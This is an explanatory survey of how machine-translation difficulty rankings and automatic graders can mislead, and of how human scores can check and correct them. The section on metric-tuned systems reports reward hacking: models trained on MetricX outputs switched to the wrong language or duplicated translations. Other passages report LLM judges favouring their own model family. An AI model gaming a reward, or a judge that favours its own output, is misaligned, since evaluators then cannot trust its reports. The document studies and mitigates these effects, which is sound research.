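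A project can check its grader by having people score translations from the top quarter of the ranking and computing the correlation between their scores and the grader's within that group. If the correlation is close to zero, the project should treat the texts in that quarter as equally easy. Little is lost by doing this if the aim is to find the hardest texts. For finding texts that need no human check, a yes-or-no question is more useful than a score, and WMT 2026 has a separate task for detecting segments without errors.

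### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Overrated translations can be worse for a difficulty ranking than underrated ones, because nobody has a reason to check a text that scores well. Translations are often overrated when they are fluent but unfaithful. For example, COMETKiwi ranked the translation model ALMA-13B-R near the top of six systems, but Gao and colleagues' own method, which asks an LLM about faithfulness separately, ranked it second from last on faithfulness. This compares one automatic grader with another, but the LLM had matched the annotators' judgements of faithfulness in 65 to 73 percent of clear cases.

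In an extreme case, a grader gives a high score to fluent text in the wrong language. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a system translated a sentence about gymnastics into Korean instead of Chinese, and xCOMET gave it 97.9 out of 100. Many graders don't take the requested language as an input, so a correct translation into any language can score well.

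Kanojia and colleagues found the problem on a larger scale. In an early version of their method, software ranked each document's candidate translations by MetricX and COMETKiwi scores and kept the best. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian texts that the identifier had mistaken for Malay, but the other 145 seem to have been real failures. Of the 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian, and of the 198 to be translated into Belarusian, 50 came out in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Speech accounted for 127 of the 154 flagged translations.

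Those documents would rank as easy to translate into Kazakh, although a system had failed to write Kazakh at all. Checking for agreement between systems only partly prevents this error. When the team preferred candidates that resembled the other leading ones, the number of flagged documents fell from 154 to 87. But if several systems answer in Russian, their translations will resemble one another, and their scores in an artificial crowd will also agree.

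A language check works much better. The team lowered the score of any candidate that the language identifier placed in the wrong language, in proportion to the identifier's confidence, and the count fell to zero. The average MetricX penalty was only about 0.05 higher than with the same method without the check. Close relatives such as Indonesian and Malay still need a manual check.

Detecting other unfaithful translations requires checking their content. Liu and colleagues match words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If P is the share of translated words with a match and R is the share of source words with one, the score is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a source has 10 words and its translation has 16, with 8 matches. Then P = 0.5 and R = 0.8, and the padding lowers the score to 0.62. The measure would miss a wrong date if it were similar enough to the correct one to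 count as a match, so it also helps to compare the numbers and names on both sides.

Newer graders have fixed some of these errors. MetricX-24 fails to detect far fewer missing sentences than its predecessor, though it still gave the Russian texts good scores. MetricX-25 takes the names of the languages as input. The WMT 2025 organisers knew of the problem, so they stated the target language in the prompt for the LLM judges.

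### LLM judges and their own model family

An LLM judge may also overrate translations by its own model or a closely related one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links this to judges' tendency to give higher scores to text they would have been likely to generate themselves.

Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B compare translations by slightly older models from their own series with other translations. Both chose the translations from their own series more often than the human annotators did. The effect persists in recent models, at least outside translation. In a November 2026 medical test, reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight LLMs ranked their own and one another's answers. Each judge placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average.

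*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The GPT and Claude judges also overrated output from other models in their families, so barring a judge from grading its own translations may not be enough to prevent the bias.

A judge model may give its own answers high scores because they are better, so high scores alone don't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with a trusted outside judgement of the same answers. Where no trusted judgement exists, a second judge can be a rough substitute. The WMT 2025 preliminary ranking used GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges, and both also took part as translators. The table shows the average scores they gave to English-to-Czech translations.

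| System | Scored by GPT-4.1 | Scored by Command A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 83.8 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 84.4 | 78.4 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 4 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 4.4 |
| Command A | 82.5 | 78.2 | 4.3 |

GPT-4.1 gave all six systems higher scores than Command A did. For the four systems that were not judges, the gap averaged 5.9 points. It was slightly smaller for GPT-4.1's own translations, so there is no sign that GPT-4.1 favoured them. For Command A's translations, the gap was 1.6 points below the average, which would fit a small preference by Command A for its own work, but the gap was almost as small for Claude 4, which was not a judge.

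*M-GATE* (2026) did a similar check with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini as the judges. The benchmark has systems translate English sentences into another language and back, and each judge compares the two English versions. The paper compared each judge's score with the mean of the other two and found a small preference for the judge's own model (0.035 on the scoring scale, 95 percent interval 0.014 to 0.056). Most of this preference came from Gemini. The judges saw only English, which may have made their own style harder to recognise.

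When ranking texts by difficulty, a judge's constant bonus for one system matters less than a misunderstanding it shares with the translator. In "City get a nice easy draw at home", a model might take "draw" to mean a tied match. If a judge from the same family makes the same mistake, it will approve the mistranslation, and a hard text will look easy. The studies above measured how much judges favour systems overall, so they do not show how often this happens. To look for such cases, one can subtract the other judges' average from the suspect judge's score for each text and read the texts with the largest differences.

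The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family with no system among those being graded. If that is impractical, each translation can be graded by a panel with no judges from the family of the system that produced it. The panel's members may still make the same mistakes.

### Systems tuned with the metric that grades them

Developers also use graders to improve translations. In reranking, a system writes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest QE score. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, it uses an automatic metric to compare each candidate with the others and keeps the one most similar to them on average. *When is more search useful?* (2026) describes both methods. Developers can also use a metric to select training data or as a reward during training. Grading the system with the same or a related metric then causes what *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal,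 Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls *metric interference*.

Choosing the translation with the highest score inflates that score, even if no one intends it. Suppose a system writes 20 equally good candidates and the grader's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest score will be about 1.87σ too high on average. If hard texts produce more varied candidates, the grader's errors on them will probably vary more too. Suppose an easy text has a true quality of 90 and σ = 2, and a hard one has a true quality of 80 and σ = 6. The selected translations will score about 93.7 and 91.2 on average, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.5.

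Pombal and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2. The table shows its English-to-Chinese scores for ordinary output and for output that MBR decoding chose from 20 candidates. BLEURT is a trained metric, like COMET-22 and COMETKiwi.

| Output | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2 | 81.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| Chosen with COMET-22 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
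| Chosen with BLEURT | 87.1 | 81.7 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

Each metric used for selection gave its highest score to the output it had helped select. COMETKiwi's scores also rose, although it was not used for selection, while chrF's fell. These scores cannot show which metric is right, because chrF also penalises good rewordings. Human scores from WMT 2024 are better evidence. A larger Tower-v2 system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking.

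The distortion was also uneven across texts. COMET-22 and chrF still agreed on the direction of change for about 63 percent of the segments, and a minority of segments caused most of the disagreement. Subtracting the same amount from all of a system's scores would therefore leave the ranking of texts distorted.

LLM judges have the same problem. When the team chose Chinese-to-English translations with the judge Prometheus 2, that judge's average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while both COMET-22 and chrF fell. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a translation system for classical texts, the system's internal judge, which routes the work, scored the output 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than a separate judge in all 12 test conditions. The paper calls this self-preference, but one judge may just be more lenient. The variation in the gap between conditions is more worrying than the gap itself, because general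 leniency should raise all scores by about the same amount. The study also found that the judge's stated score didn't match the errors it had marked in 96.4 percent of cases, with an average difference of 16 points, so software should calculate the score from those errors.

Training a model on a grader's scores can cause much worse errors. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, and used MetricX-24 as the only reward. The share of the model's output in the wrong language rose from 7.7 to 92.4 percent. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference translation, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference translation. Researchers call this *reward hacking* because the model raises its reward without doing the task better.

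Adding a language check to the reward cut the share of translations in the wrong language to 4.0 percent, but the translations became too long, averaging 79 tokens compared with 62 for the references. Adding the word-matching score brought the average down to 65 tokens. xCOMET, a related metric, did not reflect this improvement. For translations from seven languages, it fell from 70.8 to 70.3, while spBLEU, a string-matching metric, rose from 12.4 to 18.1. People preferred the final model to the original in 51 percent of English-to-Kannada comparisons and judged 39 percent to be ties.

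Kocmi and colleagues warned that they expected their preliminary WMT 2025 ranking to favour systems that rerank their output. They combined LLM judges with trained metrics to limit this bias, but noted that trained metrics tend to agree with one another and that some participants had used the organisers' judging prompt as a reward. Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. In Kanojia and colleagues' pool, the three QE models' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, mostly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones.

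Machine-written references can also favor the system that wrote them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23 percent of the substitute references in that project and got the highest chrF score against them, but it came eighth in the human ranking. The effect on the ranking as a whole was small. On segments that also had a human reference, the order of 30 systems had a Kendall correlation with the human ranking of 0.83 using the substitutes and 0.82 using the human references.

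*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes the usual precautions of using COMETKiwi only to select translations, evaluating them with five reference-based metrics, and having people score the English-to-Japanese output. Three of the five metrics are trained, like COMETKiwi, so the human scores and the two string-matching metrics provide the most independent evidence.

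Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method, MINTADJUST, learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations that were not selected using any metric. It then replaces COMET's score for the affected system with the prediction. Soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.678 to 0.685 in comparisons between the Tower-v2 system and other strong systems at WMT 2024, but stayed at 0.828 over all comparisons. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from many systems reached 0.866, but it needs reference translations.

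Someone building a difficulty ranking can avoid most of this trouble at the start, because they choose which translation systems to include and can have each produce one ordinary translation without reranking. It is best to leave out systems trained on the chosen grader or a close relative of it and, if enough others are available, systems with undocumented training.

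## Choosing hard test texts and checking the choice with people

A difficulty ranking with many mistakes can still be good enough for building a harder test, because the test only needs texts that are harder on average. Researchers can check whether the chosen texts are harder by comparing human scores for their translations with human scores for translations of randomly chosen texts.

### Keeping the hardest quarter of WMT 2024

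*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* makes this comparison with the human scores from WMT 2024. Each estimator picked the 25 percent of source texts it rated hardest, and the team looked up the scores people had given the translations of those texts. Every method except the last in the table had to pick the same texts for all target languages. A translation counts as perfect if it scored 100 under ESA or had no penalty under MQM.

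| Method of choosing | ESA mean | ESA perfect | MQM mean | MQM perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4 | 21.0% | −2.5 | 58.8% |
| LLM rating (Command A) | 83.0 | 16.1% | −3.1 | 51.1% |
| Text length | 82.7 | 14.1% | −4.5 | 43.6% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 79.1 | 12.1% | −5.1 | 39.6% |
| Artificial crowd (xCOMET) | 78.3 | 13.3% | −4.4 | 43.8% |
| Average human score, all languages | 74.9 | 13.3% | −6.6 | 32.7% |
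| Average human score, each language | 71.6 | 11.4% | −6.8 | 30.5% |

Choosing texts with the crowd lowered the mean ESA score by 6.1 points, and choosing them with Sentinel-src-24 lowered it by 5.3. Choosing by the human scores lowered it by 9.5, so the two automatic methods achieved 64 and 56 percent of the possible drop. Their real shares are probably higher, because the same human scores were used to choose the texts and to measure the result, and some texts were chosen only because a rater was unusually strict. Both methods did much better than their low DEC values (the rank correlations with human scores) might suggest.

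Choosing the longest texts removed a third of the perfect translations but lowered the mean by only 1.7 points. A system has many chances to make a small mistake in a long text, and one is enough to lose a perfect score. Under MQM, where penalties add up over the text, choosing by length did about as well as the crowd, and only Sentinel-src-24 did clearly better.

The chosen texts are still not very hard. Their translations score 78 or 79 on average, which indicates mostly small problems, and about one in eight is perfect. The pool had only 634 English texts for each target language, so a large web collection should contain harder ones.

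The team also repeated the selection within each kind of writing. Choosing by the crowd's scores lowered the ESA mean by 7.1 points for literary texts, 5.1 for social media, 4.7 for speech and 1.9 for news. There were few hard news texts to find, since even choosing by the human scores, with the same texts for all languages, lowered the news mean by at most 4.0 points. For speech, choosing the longest texts made the test slightly easier, raising the mean from 80.3 to 82.0.

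### Side effects of the selection

Selecting texts by difficulty can also make a test longer. The crowd and Sentinel-src-24 both favour long texts much more strongly than the human scores do, so the quarter of texts they rank hardest contains well over a quarter of the words. Raters take longer to score it than a random quarter, so comparisons under a fixed budget should use selections with the same number of words.

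Faulty source texts are also a concern, because a garbled sentence is hard to translate but a poor test. In the WMT 2024 data, texts that the estimators rated as harder had slightly fewer errors per word. Low scores mean hard texts, and the correlation between score and errors per word was 0.04 for the crowd and 0.12 for Sentinel-src-24. But people had already vetted these texts. Raw web text and speech transcripts contain many more faults that could affect an estimator's scores.

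Texts that produce varied translations are useful for comparing systems. The experiment measured variety by how much the translations of a text differ in meaning and wording. Texts with low human scores had clearly more varied translations, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.49. The relationship was weak for the crowd (−0.11 and −0.17) and almost absent for Sentinel-src-24 (−0.01 and −0.09). The paper concludes that both methods select texts with more diverse translations, but the evidence for Sentinel-src-24 is weak.

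The selected texts may also be harder for some systems than for others. The team correlated each estimator's scores with the human scores of one system at a time, using systems that had translated into at least five languages. Most correlations fell within a narrow range. Online-B, an anonymised public translation service, had a higher correlation than average with Sentinel-src-24, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a lower one with both estimators. A test built with these estimators could therefore be too hard for Online-B and too easy for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the team cautions that the differences may be due to chance. Gemini's lower correlation could also simply mean that it makes few errors. The scores of such a system vary little between texts, so rating noise weakens the correlation more.

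A test built with an artificial crowd has a more predictable bias against the systems in the crowd. A text enters the test partly because it is hard in general and partly because these systems happened to translate it badly. Selecting texts for those bad translations lowers the scores of the systems in the crowd but not those of other systems.

The size of the bias depends on how many systems share the work. Suppose that a text's general difficulty and each system's departure from it both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the grader makes no errors. With normally distributed scores, the hardest quarter by a four-system crowd would lower the members' average scores by 14.2 points and an outsider's by 11.4. An outsider that is exactly as good as the members would lead them by almost 3 points. In general, the outsider's fall is

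A/(A + U/k)

of a member's, where A is the variance of general difficulty, U the variance of the systems' departures, and k the number of systems. Here that is 80 percent for four systems, 50 percent for one and 94 percent for sixteen. The simplest solution is to leave the crowd's members out of the comparison. A source-only predictor avoids the problem because it doesn't translate anything.

### Difficulty sampling at WMT

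The WMT 2025 organisers chose hard test texts using Sentinel-src-25, a source-only difficulty predictor. Kocmi and colleagues report that the organisers scored every paragraph, averaged the scores over each document, and kept the documents predicted to be hardest. They did this only for news, speech and social media, because they had too few texts of other kinds to choose from.

They then read the selected documents and removed faulty ones. For speech, they had started with clips from about 2,700 videos per language. Sampling left a tenth of the transcripts, and they kept only about a third of those. Some of the rejected clips may have been unsuitable for other reasons, but the high rejection rate shows that raw material can need a lot of checking.

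Showing clearly how much harder the sampling made the test would require human scores for a random sample from the same pool. The scores by domain allow a rough comparison, because the literary texts did not go through the sampling. The table shows the best system's ESA scores, averaged over the language pairs with English as the source, except English to Maasai, where all systems failed. The 2024 column instead shows averages over all systems for random selection in the experiment above.

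| Domain | 2024, all systems | 2025, best system | Sampled for difficulty in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | 84.7 | 94.5 | No |
| Social media | 84.7 | 89.0 | Yes |
| News | 86.5 | 87.5 | Yes |
| Speech | 80.3 | 82.8 | Yes |

In 2024 literary texts scored about 2 points below news, and in 2025 they scored 7 points above it. Successful sampling would produce this change, but there are other explanations. The English literary material in 2025 came from a single amateur story, which may have been easy, and the organisers had restricted English news to opinion pieces because these tend to be more complex. The languages and systems also changed.

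The new test may not separate systems better. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead of the other models in 14 language pairs, but it may have been a better system anyway. Hard texts can widen the gap between two systems and still make it less certain. Suppose two systems differ by 1 point on 400 easy texts, and the difference varies between texts with a standard deviation of 10. The gap is then 2.0 standard errors. If they differ by 2 points on 400 hard texts with a standard deviation of 25, the gap falls to 1.6 standard errors. In the study of text selection by Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, choosing the texts with the lowest average scores ranked systems hardly better than choosing at random. The main benefit of a harder test is therefore that it leaves room for strong systems to improve.

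WMT announced different changes for 2026, which did not include difficulty sampling. The organisers did plan to choose dynamically which translations people would score, but this kind of sampling divides raters' time among the systems rather than identifying hard source texts.

Some researchers still find the 2026 texts too easy. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) give a typical example, a remark that a racehorse, apparently, was "travelling beautifully". People scored four Czech translations of it 70, 90, 90 and 100, and the marked errors were mostly matters of taste. An automatic metric gave its highest score, 86.0, to the translation that people had scored 70.

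Their alternative, the Last Translation Benchmark, relies on people to find hard texts. Contributors submit a text with a correct translation and rules that describe the mistakes to look for. The platform produces ten automatic translations, and an LLM checks each against the rules. At least eight must fail, and the human translation must pass. Another contributor then reviews the submission. One accepted sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, which implies that they are men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses.

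The rules tell the judge which mistake to check for, so a misunderstanding it shares with the translator is less of a problem. The first release has 3,456 texts in 109 languages. It is meant to expose weaknesses, so its pass rates cannot predict how well a system translates ordinary texts. The acceptance test also puts the systems that produced the ten translations at a disadvantage, for the same reason as with a crowd.

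### Filtering training data

Developers can use difficulty scores to choose training documents for a model. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere did this for a translation model with 218 billion parameters. After a first round of training, the model translated more than 90 percent of the training documents without major errors, so randomly chosen documents would have taught it little.

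The Cohere team had this early model translate each document into a randomly chosen major language, and a judge checked the result for errors. They dropped the document if the translation was largely free of errors or, when a human translation was available, if the model's version was better. Stronger models then translated the remaining documents to produce training examples, and the team kept only translations that an LLM judge scored above 70 out of 100.

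Grading a single system is appropriate here because the aim is to find that system's weaknesses. But when most documents are easy, even a fairly accurate judge will keep many easy ones by mistake. If 10 percent of the documents have a major error, and the judge detects 80 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it keeps 8 percent of all documents correctly and 4.5 percent wrongly. So 36 percent of the documents it keeps are easy. These mistakes waste some computation but do less damage than they would in a test set.

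The second filter removes the hardest documents, those that none of the stronger models can translate well enough to score 70. The final training data therefore consist of documents that were hard for the early model but manageable for a stronger one.

An LLM judge's score for the model on WMT 2025 texts rose from 71.3 after the first round of training to 81.8 after the last. Several other parts of the training changed too, so these figures do not show how much the difficulty filter contributed. One stage, which used an LLM judge's scores as a reward, worsened translations into a few low-resource languages. The team blames the judge's weakness in those languages, which would also make it a poor difficulty filter for them.

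### Rewriting texts to make them harder

If a collection has too few hard texts, software can try to make some. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* changes words in a text until Sentinel-src-25 gives it a lower score. Because Sentinel-src-25 is a neural network, the software can estimate how replacing each word would change the score. At every step it tries many of the most promising replacements and keeps the 50 best versions, with a bonus for sentences that a second model rates as grammatical.

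The more powerful version of the method also allows word fragments, which at first produces nonsense. A second phase then replaces words again until a language model assigns the text a high probability. One sentence about a report by the Iraq Study Group became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The method does not preserve meaning, so the result is best treated as a new text.

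The software searches for low Sentinel scores, so evidence that the new texts are hard has to come from their translations. The human ratings in the table use a scale from 1 to 5 and cover 25 original texts and their rewritten versions, all translated by one older system, NLLB. The xCOMET scores cover 200 texts and three systems.

| Version of the text | xCOMET | Translation quality | Grammaticality | Plausibility |
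|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Paraphrased by a model | 0.88 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Two words replaced by an LLM | 0.86 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Optimised, whole words only | 0.86 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Optimised, two phases | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Translation quality fell by at most 0.4 points, and the 95 percent intervals (about ±0.3) overlap. Grammaticality and plausibility fell by about four times as much. The rewritten texts seem harder to translate, but partly because they are bad English. xCOMET may also be unreliable on the paraphrased texts, since its scores for them fell by 0.05 although people saw no loss of quality. The two samples differ, however, which may explain part of this disagreement.

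Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite texts so that they are harder to translate. During training, the model writes several versions of a text, and the ones with higher rewards become more likely. The reward combines difficulty with grammaticality and similarity to the original in meaning and length. Difficulty meant a low Sentinel score in one form of the reward and, in another, a low COMETKiwi score averaged over Italian translations by NLLB and OPUS-MT.

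| WMT 2025 texts | Sentinel score | COMETKiwi score | Human score for translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.56 | 0.63 | 56.5 |
| Rewritten without training | −1.62 | 0.64 | 57.6 |
| Trained to lower Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 | – |
| Trained to lower COMETKiwi | −1.95 | 0.48 | 41.3 |

Training on the Sentinel score lowered only that score. COMETKiwi rated the translations slightly higher than those of the original texts. A readability measure that counts long words per sentence rose from 3.5 to 21.6 while the texts stayed about the same length, so the model had probably learned to join sentences. Sentinel-src has learned to associate complex sentences with bad translations, but making a sentence more complex does not necessarily make its translation worse. No one scored these translations by hand, so COMETKiwi may have missed some errors.

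Training on the COMETKiwi score worked better. Ten German speakers rated translations of 50 texts, and their average rating fell by 15 points, while their ratings of the English fell by 7 points for naturalness and 3 for grammaticality. The training had used Italian, so the difficulty carried over to another language. But NLLB, which produced the German translations, was also one of the two systems the model had been trained against, so the result doesn't show that the texts are equally hard for a system not used in training.

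The method also stops working if training continues too long. After 2,000 steps, the most common word pairs appeared about as often as in the original texts. After 3,500 steps, the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model that produced less difficult but more varied texts.

### Checking a ranking with a small human sample

Anyone who uses an automatic difficulty ranking can check it on their own texts with a few hundred human scores. The steps below use 300 texts.

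1. **Draw texts from the whole range.** Sort the texts by automatic score, divide them into fifths, and pick 60 at random from each. Texts from the hard end alone cannot show that they are harder than the rest, and a sample of only the two extremes would exaggerate the correlation.
2. **Collect human scores.** Translate the texts with two systems that had no part in the ranking, and have people score the 600 translations without seeing the automatic scores. At 78 seconds each, this takes 13 hours. Every rater should get texts from all five groups, so that a strict rater doesn't make one group look hard. WMT 2025 also gave all raters for a language one identical batch, which makes it possible to measure their strictness.
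3. **Calculate the DEC and an interval.** Compute tau-b for each system and average the two values. Then draw 60 texts from each group again, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep both translations of a text together, recompute the DEC, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.
4. **Compare the ranking with text length.** Compute the DEC for the word count on the same texts, and record the difference between the two DEC values in each of the 1,000 repetitions. If the interval for this difference includes zero, the sample does not show that the ranking is better than counting words.
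5. **Repeat the ranking with an unrelated grader.** If a trained QE model produced the scores, use an LLM judge from a family that has no system among the translators. Compute its DEC on the same human scores, and read the texts that one grader puts in the hardest fifth and the other in the easiest.

A sample of 300 texts is large enough to distinguish a useful ranking from a useless one. With a DEC of 0.20, the interval would run from roughly 0.12 to 0.28. Showing that a method ranks texts better than length does requires more data. On the WMT 2024 ESA scores, the crowd's DEC was 0.056 higher than that of length. If the errors in the two DEC values have a correlation of 0.5, about 560 texts would give a 50 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, and about 1,100 would give an 80 percent chance. With fewer texts, an interval for the difference that includes zero should count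 as inconclusive.

It also helps to look at the average scores of the five groups, because a single correlation may not show where the ranking works. The following figures are invented.

| Group | Average automatic score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest fifth | 62 | 68 |
| Second | 74 | 79 |
| Third | 80 | 82 |
| Fourth | 85 | 83 |
| Easiest fifth | 91 | 84 |

Each human average has a standard error of about 2 points. The ranking clearly finds the hardest fifth of the texts, but there is little evidence that it can order the other four groups. That would be enough to build a hard test set, but not to set a different price for each group.

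### Correcting an average with prediction-powered inference

The same human scores can also correct the grader's averages. Suppose someone wants to know how well systems translate a company's contracts on average. People have scored a random sample of the translations, and a grader has scored all of them. The human average is unbiased but imprecise, while the grader's average is precise but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the two:

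estimate = λ × G_U + (H_L − λ × G_L).

H_L is the average human score on the labelled texts, the ones people scored. G_L is the grader's average on the same texts, and G_U is its average on the unlabelled ones. The weight λ sets how much the grader influences the result.

If the grader averages 78 on the unlabelled texts and 80 on the labelled ones, and people average 70 on the labelled ones, the estimate at λ = 1 is

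78 + (70 − 80) = 68.

The grader scores 10 points too high on the texts people have labelled, so the method subtracts 10 from the grader's average on the rest. Equivalently, the labelled texts happen to be 2 points easier than the others by the grader's scores, so the human average of 70 is probably 2 points too high. At λ = 0 the estimate is the human average, 70, and at λ = 0.5 it is 69.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the grader is, as long as the labelled texts are a random sample of the whole collection. An equal number of random texts from each fifth of the ranking also works, but a sample of mostly hard texts would need reweighting. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise, and the best choice of λ limits that damage. Gao and colleagues give the best value as

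λ = Cov(human, grader)/((1 + L/U) × Var(grader)),

where L and U are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled texts. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

1 − r² × U/(L + U)

times the variance of the human average, where r is the correlation between the human and automatic scores. If r is 0.6 and there are 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled texts, the variance falls to 68 percent. With a very large number of unlabelled texts, it falls to 64 percent.

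To compare two systems, one replaces each score in the formulas with the difference between the systems' scores on the same text. If the human and automatic differences have a correlation of 0.6, the method saves about 0.6² = 36 percent of the human labels, so 640 labelled texts give the same precision as 1,000 without the grader. The comparison is more precise when both systems translate the same texts. On six WMT datasets, using different texts for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11 to 167 percent.

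The experiments on these datasets also show that an uncorrected grader can be very misleading. Gao and colleagues treated the average difference in human scores over a whole dataset as the truth, then calculated 95 percent intervals from small samples. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA and human scores contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those based only on human scores.

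These intervals are less reliable with few labels. In simulations with many extreme scores, the standard test produced false positives more often than it should have. Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test instead. It repeatedly picks texts at random, reverses the signs of both their human and automatic differences, and checks how often the result is as large as the original. This test has less power and assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

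The savings are likely to be smaller for measuring difficulty than for comparing systems. When xCOMET scored the same WMT 2024 translations as the human raters, its DEC was 0.221, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.34 if the scores are normally distributed. Squaring that correlation gives a saving of only about 12 percent when estimating a system's average translation quality on a collection. Newer automatic judges may do better.

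The correction also applies only to averages, not to single texts. Subtracting 10 points from every contract's score, for example, leaves the contracts in the same order. But applying the correction separately to contracts, chats and news can show which kind of writing is hardest, even if the grader is biased against one of them. This requires a separate random sample of human scores for each kind.
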